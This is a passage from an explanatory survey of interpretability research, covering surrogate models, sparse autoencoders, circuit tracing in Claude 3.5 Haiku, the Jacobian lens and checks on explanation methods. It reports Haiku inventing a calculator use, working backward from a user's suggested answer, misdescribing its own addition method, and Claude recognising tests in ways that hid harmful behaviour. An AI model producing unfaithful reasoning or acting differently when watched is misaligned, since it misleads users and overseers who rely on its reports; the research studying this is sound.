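| Transformer, about 33 million parameters | 7.80 | 6.87 | 9.10 | 7.65 |

The trees clearly beat the small transformer on this test. The comparison of sizes is less impressive, because the figure of 0.3 million includes only the trees' nodes and not the word vectors, which contain about 2.7 million numbers for the 27,455 words in the training stories. Twenty words are also too few to show whether the trees can keep track of a plot.

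People could not understand these trees by reading them, because the trees use questions such as "is entry 37 of *v* greater than 0.2?" Entry 37 has no particular meaning, and every word so far contributes to it. Gan and colleagues built a more readable version by sorting the words into 20 clusters and choosing one typical word from each, such as "Lily", "forest" or "climb". They described every other word as a weighted mixture of these 20, so a question about the "Lily" entry roughly tests whether a word similar to "Lily" has occurred.

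But the answer can be yes even if "Lily" is not in the text, because several other words may each add a little to that entry. The prediction also combines the results of many trees. Gan and colleagues show 31 nodes of the first tree, while the whole ensemble in the story test had about 300,000. The grades in the table are for the version with 100 entries, so they don't measure the quality of the text from the more readable version.

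### Trees whose questions need a neural network

A tree is much easier to read if it tests meaningful properties of the input, but detecting those properties may require a network. In *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán note that early methods like TREPAN never scaled beyond tiny networks. They keep most of an image network and replace only its last layers with an oblique tree whose tests each use few inputs. The resulting tree is often very small, with just one leaf for each type of object. It can show, for example, that one unit helps to tell shoes from bags by responding to the empty space in front of a shoe, where a bag would have a corner. The earlier layers, which compute the values of these units, remain as hard to follow as before.

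In *Large Language Models Are Interpretable Learners*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2025) describe LLM-Symbolic Programs, in which a language model answers questions written as plain-language prompts and symbolic rules determine what to do with the answers. A language model also guides how the program is built, one step at a time, from training examples. They report that these programs outperform earlier combinations of networks and rules, as well as automatic methods for improving a single prompt.

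Consider an invented program of this kind for complaints to a shop:

```
Does the customer say that the product is dangerous?
  yes: send to the safety team
  no:  Does the customer ask for money back?
         yes: send to the refunds team
         no:  send to general support
```

Anyone can see which properties matter and in what order. People can also check how often the language model answers each question correctly by reading a sample of complaints, which they cannot do for entry 37 of a vector. If the program sends a complaint to the wrong team, they can follow the path to find which answer was responsible.

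The program doesn't show how the language model recognises a dangerous product. The model might react to the word "fire" and miss a complaint about a sharp edge, and finding out why would require studying the model itself. Using such a program to explain a language model would be circular, because the program has to run a language model to answer each question. These hybrids can make a decision easier to check, but how the model answers each question remains opaque.

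### Whether a perfect copy would make the network unnecessary

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to explaining a model with a surrogate. If the explanation were completely faithful, it would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and people who don't know when it is wrong can't trust it. She recommends building interpretable models instead. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information but is no more accurate than three simple rules about age and past crimes.

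Rudin's argument is persuasive for data like criminal records, where each entry already has a clear meaning, and she limits her strongest claims about accuracy to data of this kind. For language, no readable model performs nearly as well as a network, so nobody can yet follow her advice to use one instead. An exact, readable copy of a language model would be a success even if it made the network unnecessary. A company might still run the network because it is faster, and use the copy for audits.

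The problem of the other 10% is also less serious when both models are available, because one can run them on the same case and disregard the surrogate if they disagree. But this checks only the outputs, and Rudin's second argument is that a surrogate can give the same outputs for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's predictions and concluded that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. Even agreement on every real case would not show which properties the original uses. If a model takes race as an input, one can change only that input and see whether the prediction changes, but this tests the model directly, without a surrogate.

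### Copies that fail on new inputs

A copy can also agree with a network on familiar inputs but differ from it on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using copies made by simplifying a transformer's internal calculations. These copies were not trained on the transformer's outputs, but they raise the same question of whether agreement on one set of inputs carries over to another.

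Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers on nested brackets of 20 types, up to ten levels deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the opening bracket it matches. They then simplified the model by reducing the queries and keys in the second layer from 32 dimensions to as few as four. On familiar arrangements of brackets, the simplified model made almost exactly the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified model often disagreed with it, so someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated the original.

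Another simplification, which made the attention head put all its weight on the token with the highest score, had the opposite effect. This copy matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better when brackets were nested more deeply than in training. An auditor who relied on it would have missed some of the transformer's failures.

Similar gaps appeared in larger models trained to complete Java code when they were tested on other programming languages. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head, which seems to be an induction head, reduced agreement on such names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in other languages. There was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java code.

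A likely reason is that a simplification keeps whatever varies most in the network's activations, which may not be what matters on new inputs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. The network could identify the easy feature perfectly using only the two directions in which its activations varied most, but it did no better than chance on the hard feature with fewer than four directions.

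Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification to more varied data might reduce the gaps. Varied data is easier to get for surrogates trained on outputs, because the network can label any input, even a strange one whose correct answer nobody knows. But someone still has to think of the right inputs, and a random sample may never contain a hidden keyword like the one the Turing Institute's team planted.

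## Case studies of large language models: how much has been described

A surrogate can match a language model's outputs while using entirely different steps. To find the model's own steps, researchers choose one behaviour, trace it through the layers, and test their account with interventions.

### The name circuit in GPT-2

An early example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), examines how the smallest GPT-2 model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next token is "Mary". According to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), the model gets about 80% of such sentences right.

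Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups. Some heads detect at the second "John" that this name has occurred before. Others carry that information to the end of the sentence and turn attention away from "John". A third set, the name-mover heads, then attends to the remaining name and copies it. The procedure is to collect the names, drop the repeated one and output the other. The remaining groups complicate this description, because they include heads that make the right answer less likely and backup heads that start copying names only when researchers disable the usual ones.

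The team tested whether the circuit alone behaves like the whole model, whether it includes every head that takes part, and whether every head in it is necessary. The results supported the account but also pointed to gaps. The main measure was how much higher the model scores "Mary" than "John", so the circuit doesn't explain why the model predicts a name rather than "the" or "his". It also covers only one type of sentence, and the same heads have other functions in other texts.

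### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

An attention head is too large to have a single meaning, and even a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with the others.

Two numbers can hold three features in this way. Suppose that features A, B and C have the directions

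A = (1, 0), B = (−1/2, √3/2), C = (−1/2, −√3/2)

which point away from each other at 120 degrees. A later layer reads each feature by taking the inner product with its direction and applying ReLU. If only A is present, the inner products are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If A and B are both present, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so both features look weaker than they are. If all three are present, the directions cancel out and nothing is left. The arrangement therefore works well only for features that seldom occur together. It also makes the first number meaningless on its own, since A raises it while B and C lower it. With thousands of entries, a vector has room for far more directions than entries, and the overlaps can be much smaller.

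A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to recover these directions. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record its vector *x* at one layer. The autoencoder turns *x* into a much longer list of numbers *f* and then tries to rebuild *x* from the list:

*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

rebuilt *x* = *Df* + *c*

Training adjusts the matrices *E* and *D* and the constants *b* and *c* to minimise

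(distance between *x* and rebuilt *x*)² + λ · (sum of the entries of *f*)

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second, weighted by λ, makes most entries of *f* zero for any given token. Afterwards, people or other language models label each entry, for example as "legal language", based on the texts in which it is active. These labels need further tests because autoencoders find readable features even in networks with random weights.

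The rebuilt vector never exactly matches the original. Researchers call the missing part "dark matter", and losing it can make the model much worse. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, cite an autoencoder with 16 million entries for one layer of OpenAI's GPT-4. When the rebuilt vectors replaced the originals in that layer, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as it had after 10% of its training compute.

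### Building a replacement model

A list of active features for one layer doesn't show how they produce the features of the next layer. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic addressed this in March 2025. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but imitates the calculation of the feed-forward units instead of rebuilding a vector. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one:

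features *a*ₗ at layer *l* = JumpReLU(*E*ₗ*x*ₗ)

imitated output at layer *l* = sum of *D*ₖ→ₗ *a*ₖ over all layers *k* up to *l*

JumpReLU works like ReLU but also sets small positive numbers to zero. The team applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active at each token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active. The normalised error in the imitated outputs averaged 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku.

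Replacing all the feed-forward units with the transcoder, while leaving attention as it was, produces a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The test left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so the figure excludes many easy tokens and isn't directly comparable with the 44% to 57% that Nguyen found for simple n-gram rules. But matching half of the harder tokens falls far short of converting the model, even though the replacement keeps the original attention. The higher error for Haiku gives no reason to expect a better match there.

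Ameisen and colleagues therefore explain predictions with a different model, a "local" replacement model that they build for each prompt. It adds the transcoder's errors back in as fixed numbers, and keeps the attention weights and normalization denominators at the values they had for that prompt. Its outputs are then identical to the original model's, but only for that prompt, and the corrections guarantee this match however bad the features are.

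The gain is that everything between the features becomes linear, since an attention head with fixed mixing weights is linear. The input to each feature is therefore a plain sum:

contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* = activation of *s* · weight from *s* to *t*

An attribution graph displays these contributions as arrows running from the tokens of the prompt, through the active features, to the prediction. The errors appear as extra nodes that nobody can interpret. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program deletes the nodes with little influence on the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so the researchers then group by hand the features with similar roles and draw a much simpler diagram of the groups.

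### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), a companion study of Haiku, examines how the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Haiku could reach this answer by first identifying the state as Texas, or through a memorised connection between the two cities. The graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin", but there is also a direct connection from Dallas to "Austin".

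The graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for capitals largely unaffected, and Haiku named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because the account predicted which wrong answer the change would produce.

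In another case, Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and wrote the rhyming line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Changing these features at the line break changed the final word, but changing them at other tokens had no effect. Features for planned words were found in about half of the poems examined. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

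Broader tests gave more mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues ranked how strongly features influence one another in the graph, then ranked the effects of removing those features from the original model. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72. When they made the same changes in the local replacement and in the original, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew with each layer, and the sizes of the effects eventually diverged badly. In the individual case studies, they usually changed whole groups of features at once and picked the layers where this had the largest effect. These checks support coarse claims, such as that a Texas step contributes to "Austin", much better than they support the individual arrows in the graph.

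### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of Haiku's mechanisms, and that the published cases are a biased sample.

Attention causes many of the failures. In one of the team's examples, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats the word "Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that attention went to that token because "Aunt" came before it. Ameisen and colleagues concede that older work on induction heads explained this better. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended shows that Haiku copied the letter of the right option, but not how it identified that option as right.

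Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added attention to the graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention score multiplies a query by a key, and each of these is roughly a sum of features, so the score splits into one term for every pair of features. Huang and colleagues used the same kind of splitting to turn small transformers into programs. The number of terms is a problem in a large model, because a single score has about 55,000 terms when each of the two tokens has 235 active features.

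The errors can also hide the whole mechanism behind a response. When a user requested malicious code in words that mixed capital and small letters, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes for those words were errors, and nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

Another difficulty is that an explanation may depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. Explaining why Haiku makes up facts about a person requires knowing why these features were inactive, but the graphs normally show only active features.

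Large transcoders tend to split one concept into many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and the features became more specific as the transcoder grew. So a more accurate replacement may take more work to read.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for models with public weights. On the website Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. Outsiders can therefore check the method, though they cannot repeat the experiments on Haiku, whose weights are secret.

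### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Addition is the easiest case to examine, because researchers can run a model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when each feature is active. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found several paths in Haiku that work in parallel. These are the two most different ones:

| | Features of the two numbers | Combined feature | Feature of the result |
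|---|---|---|---|
| Exact path | One ends in 6, the other in 9 | 6 + 9 in the last digits | The sum ends in 5 |
| Rough path | One is near 36, the other near 60 | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | The sum is near 92 |

The two results determine the answer only when combined. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the rough estimate only has to be within five of the true sum. The closest such number to 92 is 95. No step carries a 1 from the last digits to the tens, because the rough path estimates the size of the whole sum directly.

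The combined features in the middle are necessary for a mathematical reason. Suppose that a feature read the two numbers directly and became active whenever *p*(first number) + *q*(second number) exceeded a threshold. For any functions *p* and *q*,

[*p*(1) + *q*(4)] + [*p*(2) + *q*(3)] = [*p*(1) + *q*(3)] + [*p*(2) + *q*(4)]

A feature that adds a contribution from each digit and responds when the total exceeds a threshold can't detect only the pairs that sum to 5. If it responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because those pairs use the same four contributions. The network therefore needs an intermediate stage, and Haiku uses what amounts to a memorised addition table for single digits.

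When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku answered 98. The answer was still about the right size, but its last digit was that of 9 + 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" should then have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. The researchers could disturb the paths separately, which suggests that the paths are real, but the account doesn't yet predict every answer.

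The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in texts that contain no sums. One is a reference list that includes an article from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, Haiku predicted 1998 instead of 1995. An explanation of addition that covered only prompts with a plus sign would leave out this use.

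### Many heuristics or one algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already found something similar in the individual feed-forward units of other models. Each important unit recognises a simple pattern, such as a number in a certain range or a result with a certain ending, and raises the scores of the matching answers. One unit most raises the scores of "5", "005" and "05", along with less obviously related numbers such as "948", and they class it partly as a heuristic for results from 4 to 6. The right answer gets support from many units at once, none of which solves the problem alone, and they call this a "bag of heuristics".

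Ameisen and colleagues agree, but found that the heuristics build on one another, so "graph of heuristics" would be a better description. They counted 2,931 features with a prominent role in two-digit addition in the 18-layer model, or about one for every three or four of the 10,000 sums. Many of these features may only indicate that the text is about numbers. Even so, the count is large compared with what the school method needs, which is a table of 100 digit pairs and a rule for carrying.

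For these sums, a program that uses the school method would be short and would almost always match the model's answers, but it would misdescribe how the model works. It would also make different mistakes from the model. An exact last digit and a rough size are enough to determine the sum of two-digit numbers, but not the middle digits of a long sum. This may partly explain why language models often fail on long sums when they have to answer at once.

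But "many heuristics" may not be the only correct description. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied the vectors that language models use for numbers and found repeating patterns that fit the Clock method, which Nanda and colleagues discovered in a small transformer. Ameisen and colleagues think the features they found largely show exact and rough versions of this method, although some, such as one for numbers that start with 95, don't fit it. If they are right, some of the heuristics could be parts of a simpler algorithm that the transcoder has split up.

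### Why written reasoning is not a conversion

A language model can describe its own methods incorrectly, although asking it for a description seems to be the simplest form of conversion. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had arrived at 95, it said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The graph for the addition again shows the parallel paths, with no carrying.

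Haiku learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and it learned to add through whatever adjustments made its predictions more accurate, so its explanation need not match its method. Lipton had warned about plausible but wrong explanations of this kind.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer has a better claim to be an explanation, because the model reads it back and can depend on it. In one of three cases that Lindsey and colleagues compared, Haiku was asked to use the square root of 0.64, and it computed the square root of 64 on the way. In another, it was asked to use the cosine of 23,423. It claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation, though they note that their method could have missed one.

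In the third case, the user also said they had worked out a final answer of 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph shows that it worked backward to this number from the user's 4 and the coming multiplication by 5. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Haiku's "calculation" changed to fit. In the square-root problem, a false suggestion didn't change the result. So written reasoning can be accurate or made up, and a reader can't tell which from the text alone. The team had a clear idea of what to look for in these cases, but knowing what to look for would be much harder in an ordinary conversation.

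A model's written reasoning, even if accurate, lists only some intermediate results for one prompt, so it is not a conversion of the model. Each token of the reasoning takes a complete pass through all the layers. If Haiku writes "6 + 9 = 15" and then relies on the 15, the text correctly describes one step but not how the network got from 6 and 9 to 15. It also doesn't show what the model would do with a different prompt.

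### Reading words from the middle layers

A method from July 2026 looks for thoughts that a model could put into words but doesn't write down. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a tiny change to the vector at a middle layer would change the vectors at the last layer, both for the same token and for all later ones. They average the result over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix *J* for each layer. The average is important because it keeps what a vector generally makes the model inclined to write and removes most of what is special to one prompt. They then treat the middle vector *h* as if it were ready for output:

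score of each token = output matrix · normalised (*Jh*)

The Jacobian lens, named after the matrix of effects it uses, gives a short list of the highest-scoring words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote only the numbers, but the words listed for its middle layers included "halfway", "done" and "thoughts". When the model read code with a bug, the lens showed that it had detected the bug.

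At any moment only a few of these words are strongly present. Gurnee and colleagues use the name "J-space" for the part of the vectors that such small sets of words can describe, and they find that most of the model's features lie outside it. Anthropic reports that when researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still wrote fluently, used correct grammar and recalled simple facts, but it lost the ability to reason in more complex ways.

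This is useful progress on a part of the computation that people may care about most. In safety tests, the lens revealed words such as "fake" and "fictional" when Claude seemed to recognise that it was being tested, and removing these representations sometimes led to harmful behaviour that had not appeared in the test. But the lens shows the contents of some intermediate steps, not the rules that lead from one to the next. It is also approximate, mostly finds concepts that a single token can express, and produces mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Outside confirmation is at an early stage. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example on an open model.

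### Taking the weights apart

All of these methods describe activations, and the replacement model calculates them with weights of its own. Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the company Goodfire, want to break up the original weights instead. They trained a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters on ordinary text and wrote each of its 24 main weight matrices as a sum of simple pieces:

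*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the incoming vector points in the direction *v* and adds that much of *u* to the output. A matrix can be split into such pieces in countless ways, and the method searches for a split in which each prediction depends on as few pieces as possible.

"Make no difference" has to be a strict condition. Suppose that one piece raises the score of "pie" by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that only removed them together would count both as irrelevant, although each has a large effect. The method therefore requires that removing the unneeded pieces in any combination, wholly or partly, leave the output unchanged. There are too many combinations to try them all, so during training a second process searches for the most damaging ones.

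The result has about 10,000 pieces in use, and processing each token requires an average of 205 of them. Many respond to recognisable kinds of text. The team used the pieces to trace how the model closes brackets and chooses between pronouns such as "his" and "her", and edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts words for emotions.

Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well the pieces predict text. The loss is the average of −ln(probability of the right token), so lower is better. The last column shows how much of the original training would have led to the same loss:

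| Pieces in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces and random fractions of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column falls steeply because the final small improvements take up most of the training. A loss of 2.94 instead of 2.71 means the right token typically gets about a fifth less probability. By this measure, the decomposition of a whole small model does slightly better than the autoencoder did for one layer of GPT-4, although Bushnaq and colleagues caution that the two models may not be comparable.

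The strict condition holds less well the longer a search looks for the most damaging combination of unneeded pieces. After a 20-step search, the model still wrote partly sensible text, but after 160 steps its predictions no longer resembled the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance to such searches is desirable, but the result means that the pieces are only approximately unneeded.

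The pieces also don't make the model shorter. Each consists of two vectors with 768 or 3,072 entries, so 10,000 of them contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, while the matrices they describe have about 28 million. Only about 2% of the pieces are needed for any one token, which in Lipton's terms helps with a single prediction but not with the size of the whole model.

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) use a more recent method that breaks up activations and weights together. Each piece of a weight matrix must read or write a feature found in the model's activations, which rules out many possible ways to divide the weights. They applied the method to Qwen-3-8B, which is over 100 times the size of Goodfire's model, and recovered mechanisms for the same task with names that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2. People use Qwen-3-8B in practice, but the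 method recovered only selected mechanisms, not everything the model does.

### Whether to aim for a complete account

When Anthropic released its circuit-tracing results, it wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that developers don't understand how models do most of what they do. Researchers disagree about whether to try to explain everything a model does.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, made the optimistic case in an April 2025 essay. He compared the goal to a brain scan that could reveal whether a model is inclined to deceive people or seek power. He described a race between interpretability and the growing abilities of models, and recent discoveries of features and circuits had convinced him that interpretability could win. Anthropic's target was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems with a model by 2027. This target is ambitious, but it falls short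 of a full conversion, because a method could detect most problems without explaining everything the model does.

A month later, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that the mechanistic programme is misguided. They regard neural networks as complex systems, like the weather or a human brain, whose behaviour people can't derive by studying the smallest parts. They see little reason to think that anyone could compress a model that takes up terabytes into an account a person could grasp. They also point to a long series of methods that attracted much enthusiasm and money but produced few practical results. They prefer to work from the top down, studying and controlling patterns that spread over many units and correspond to concepts such as honesty.

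The argument about size is strong for facts, because random facts can't be compressed. It is weaker for procedures, because a network whose exact program has 16 million lines can still do something that can be described in three lines. Findings from large models so far lie between these extremes. The step from Dallas through Texas to Austin is short and readable, but two-digit addition involves thousands of features. Past disappointments are a reason to doubt current methods, but they don't prove that every future method will fail. Some results also combine elements of the two approaches. The Jacobian lens, for example, is used to find high-level concepts but relies on detailed measurements of the network.

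In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced that it had moved away from complete reverse engineering. Nanda himself had earlier decoded how a small transformer does addition on a clock face. The team had found that sparse autoencoders did worse than much simpler methods at practical jobs such as detecting harmful requests. It now starts from a concrete safety problem, tries the simplest method first, and measures success on a task with a known result. If partial understanding is enough to catch a deceptive model, waiting for a complete account would waste time that may be short. But a method that works on the test task may fail on a problem nobody thought to test, and it is hard to predict when without understanding the mechanism.

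That risk is the main reason others still pursue the full aim. Leo Gao, whose team at OpenAI trained transformers whose weights are mostly zero, argued in the same month that an understanding of the real mechanisms is more likely to hold up in new situations and new models. Bushnaq and colleagues give similar reasons. They want to change a model's algorithm precisely and to predict how the model will behave on texts unlike those they studied, and they think a replacement with a different structure makes both harder. They admit in a footnote that this assumes networks outside the laboratory have true mechanisms.

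The argument for the pragmatic approach is stronger for checking the models that companies release now, because a tool that detects one kind of deception is useful even if most of the model remains unexplained. Of these aims, only a complete account would amount to a conversion, and nobody has come close to one for a commercial model. The two sides disagree partly in their forecasts, and repeating the same measurements on larger models would help. Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection would be much weaker if the share of training compute that a decomposition recovers stayed level or rose as models grew, without a matching increase in the number of pieces needed for each token.

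## Checks on explanations: known systems, rival accounts and human readers

The accounts of how Haiku adds and rhymes passed some intervention tests, but nobody can compare them with the true mechanisms, which are unknown. Researchers can make this comparison for systems that people designed, and so learn how far to trust a method of explanation.

### A microprocessor as a test case

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard methods of neuroscience to a computer chip, the MOS 6502. Early home computers and the Atari Video Game System used the 6502 or a close variant, the 6507. Another team had photographed the chip's 3,510 transistors under a microscope and built a simulation that gives the state of each one at every moment. Engineers know exactly how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it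 out, for example by sending the contents of two registers (small stores for numbers) to an adder. The adder is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall). Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of 1,565 others made no difference. Some of the remaining transistors stopped only one game when disabled, but they belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, so it would be wrong to call them "Donkey Kong transistors". The result would probably not carry over to other games.

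They also looked for transistors that switched on more often when the most recently drawn pixel had a certain brightness. A few showed this pattern strongly, as some cells in the visual system do. But none of the five they present has a direct role in setting the brightness.

Other methods recovered some facts about the chip. An analysis of the wiring identified the transistors that store information between ticks of the clock. A statistical method summarized all the activity as six components, which contained the clock signal and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. A third method tested whether activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but for the game Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

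None of this revealed the cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions, or the hierarchy of gates, adders and registers. Jonas and Kording had complete recordings of a system much simpler than a brain, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the failure.

Jonas and Kording's result is a warning to researchers who study language models, since they can also record everything, but it doesn't directly test their current methods. Disabling a part shows only whether the system needs it, whereas swapping in a value from another run can test a specific claim about what the part represents. Jonas and Kording add that disabling transistors could have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Researchers can arrange something similar in a language model by giving it only addition problems.

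### Transformers compiled from known programs

A closer test requires a transformer that contains a known program. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that turns programs in RASP, the language modelled on the transformer, into weights. This is the reverse of what Huang and colleagues did when they extracted programs from trained networks. One of the compiled programs computes what share of the symbols so far are *x*'s:

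```
1  is_x = 1 where the token is "x", otherwise 0
2  share = average of is_x over all positions so far
```

For "xacx" the result is 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled transformer, the vector at each position has 14 entries: 12 for the input, one for *is_x* and one for *share*. A feed-forward unit carries out line 1, and an attention head in the next layer carries out line 2. Researchers can test an interpretability method on this network by checking whether the method finds these two parts and no others.

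The drawback is that compiled transformers are too tidy. Each variable has its own vector entries, and most weights are zero. To make them more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a matrix that compresses the vectors into fewer entries, so that variables have to share them. The network for counting *x*'s still worked with 6 entries instead of 14.

A network for sorting numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate after compression, but it no longer followed the program exactly. The original network stores each number's target position by putting a 1 in one of several entries. The compressed version seems to use a single entry, whose size gives the position, even though it was trained to match the original at every layer as well as in its output. Lindner and colleagues could therefore no longer treat the program as a correct explanation of this network. They regard tests on compiled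 models as a "minimum bar" that a method should pass, not as proof that it works on language models.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) offer a compromise. They train a transformer in the usual way, by small adjustments to all its weights, but to follow a chosen circuit. During training, they replace an intermediate value from one input with the corresponding value from another, both in the circuit and in the matching part of the transformer, and penalise any difference between the circuit's output and the transformer's. An earlier version of this training allowed parts of the network outside the intended circuit to take over some of the calculation without the network failing any test. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues also penalise the network if replacing values in those other parts changes its output. They produced 86 transformers with known circuits and much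 more natural-looking weights. One of them uses a simplified version of the circuit for names that Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2.

### Looking for circuits that people already know

Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these transformers to compare five automatic methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which removes connections that make little difference to the output, was clearly better than a method that learns which components to keep. A faster method, which estimates the effect of each connection instead of measuring it, did poorly, but an improved version was a strong competitor to ACDC.

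Some failures have a simple logical cause. Suppose either of two signals is enough to produce an output, as in an OR gate. If a researcher starts from a normal run and disables one signal, the output doesn't change because the other signal still works. Testing the signals one at a time can therefore miss both. Starting with both disabled and restoring one would bring the output back. In an AND gate, where the output needs both signals, disabling one removes the output, but restoring only one has no effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) derives this pattern for several families of methods and confirms it in a small transformer with known gates. The backup heads in GPT-2, which copy names only when the usual heads are disabled, look like a naturally occurring example of an OR gate.

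*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that each combination of method and measure finds only some of the attention heads in the known circuit for names, and that different combinations find different subsets. The circuit itself is not fully known, since Wang and colleagues found it by experiment and reported gaps in it. The 2026 paper also notes that many tests are too lenient because they keep every outgoing connection of a selected head, including connections that the method didn't identify, which can make an incomplete circuit look better than it is.

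The usual score, faithfulness, can also be higher for the worse of two circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four methods 30 times on each of 14 tasks, producing 1,680 circuits. Even between circuits of the same size from the same method, the one with the higher faithfulness score was sometimes worse by a separate measure of behaviour. How often this happened depended on the kind of intervention used to compute the score, so a faithfulness score means little without a description of that intervention.

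### Causal abstraction

Suppose that a network receives three numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and returns (*a* + *b*) × *c*. Two simple algorithms do this:

| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Sum first | *s* = *a* + *b* | output = *s* × *c* |
| Products first | *p* = *a* × *c* and *q* = *b* × *c* | output = *p* + *q* |

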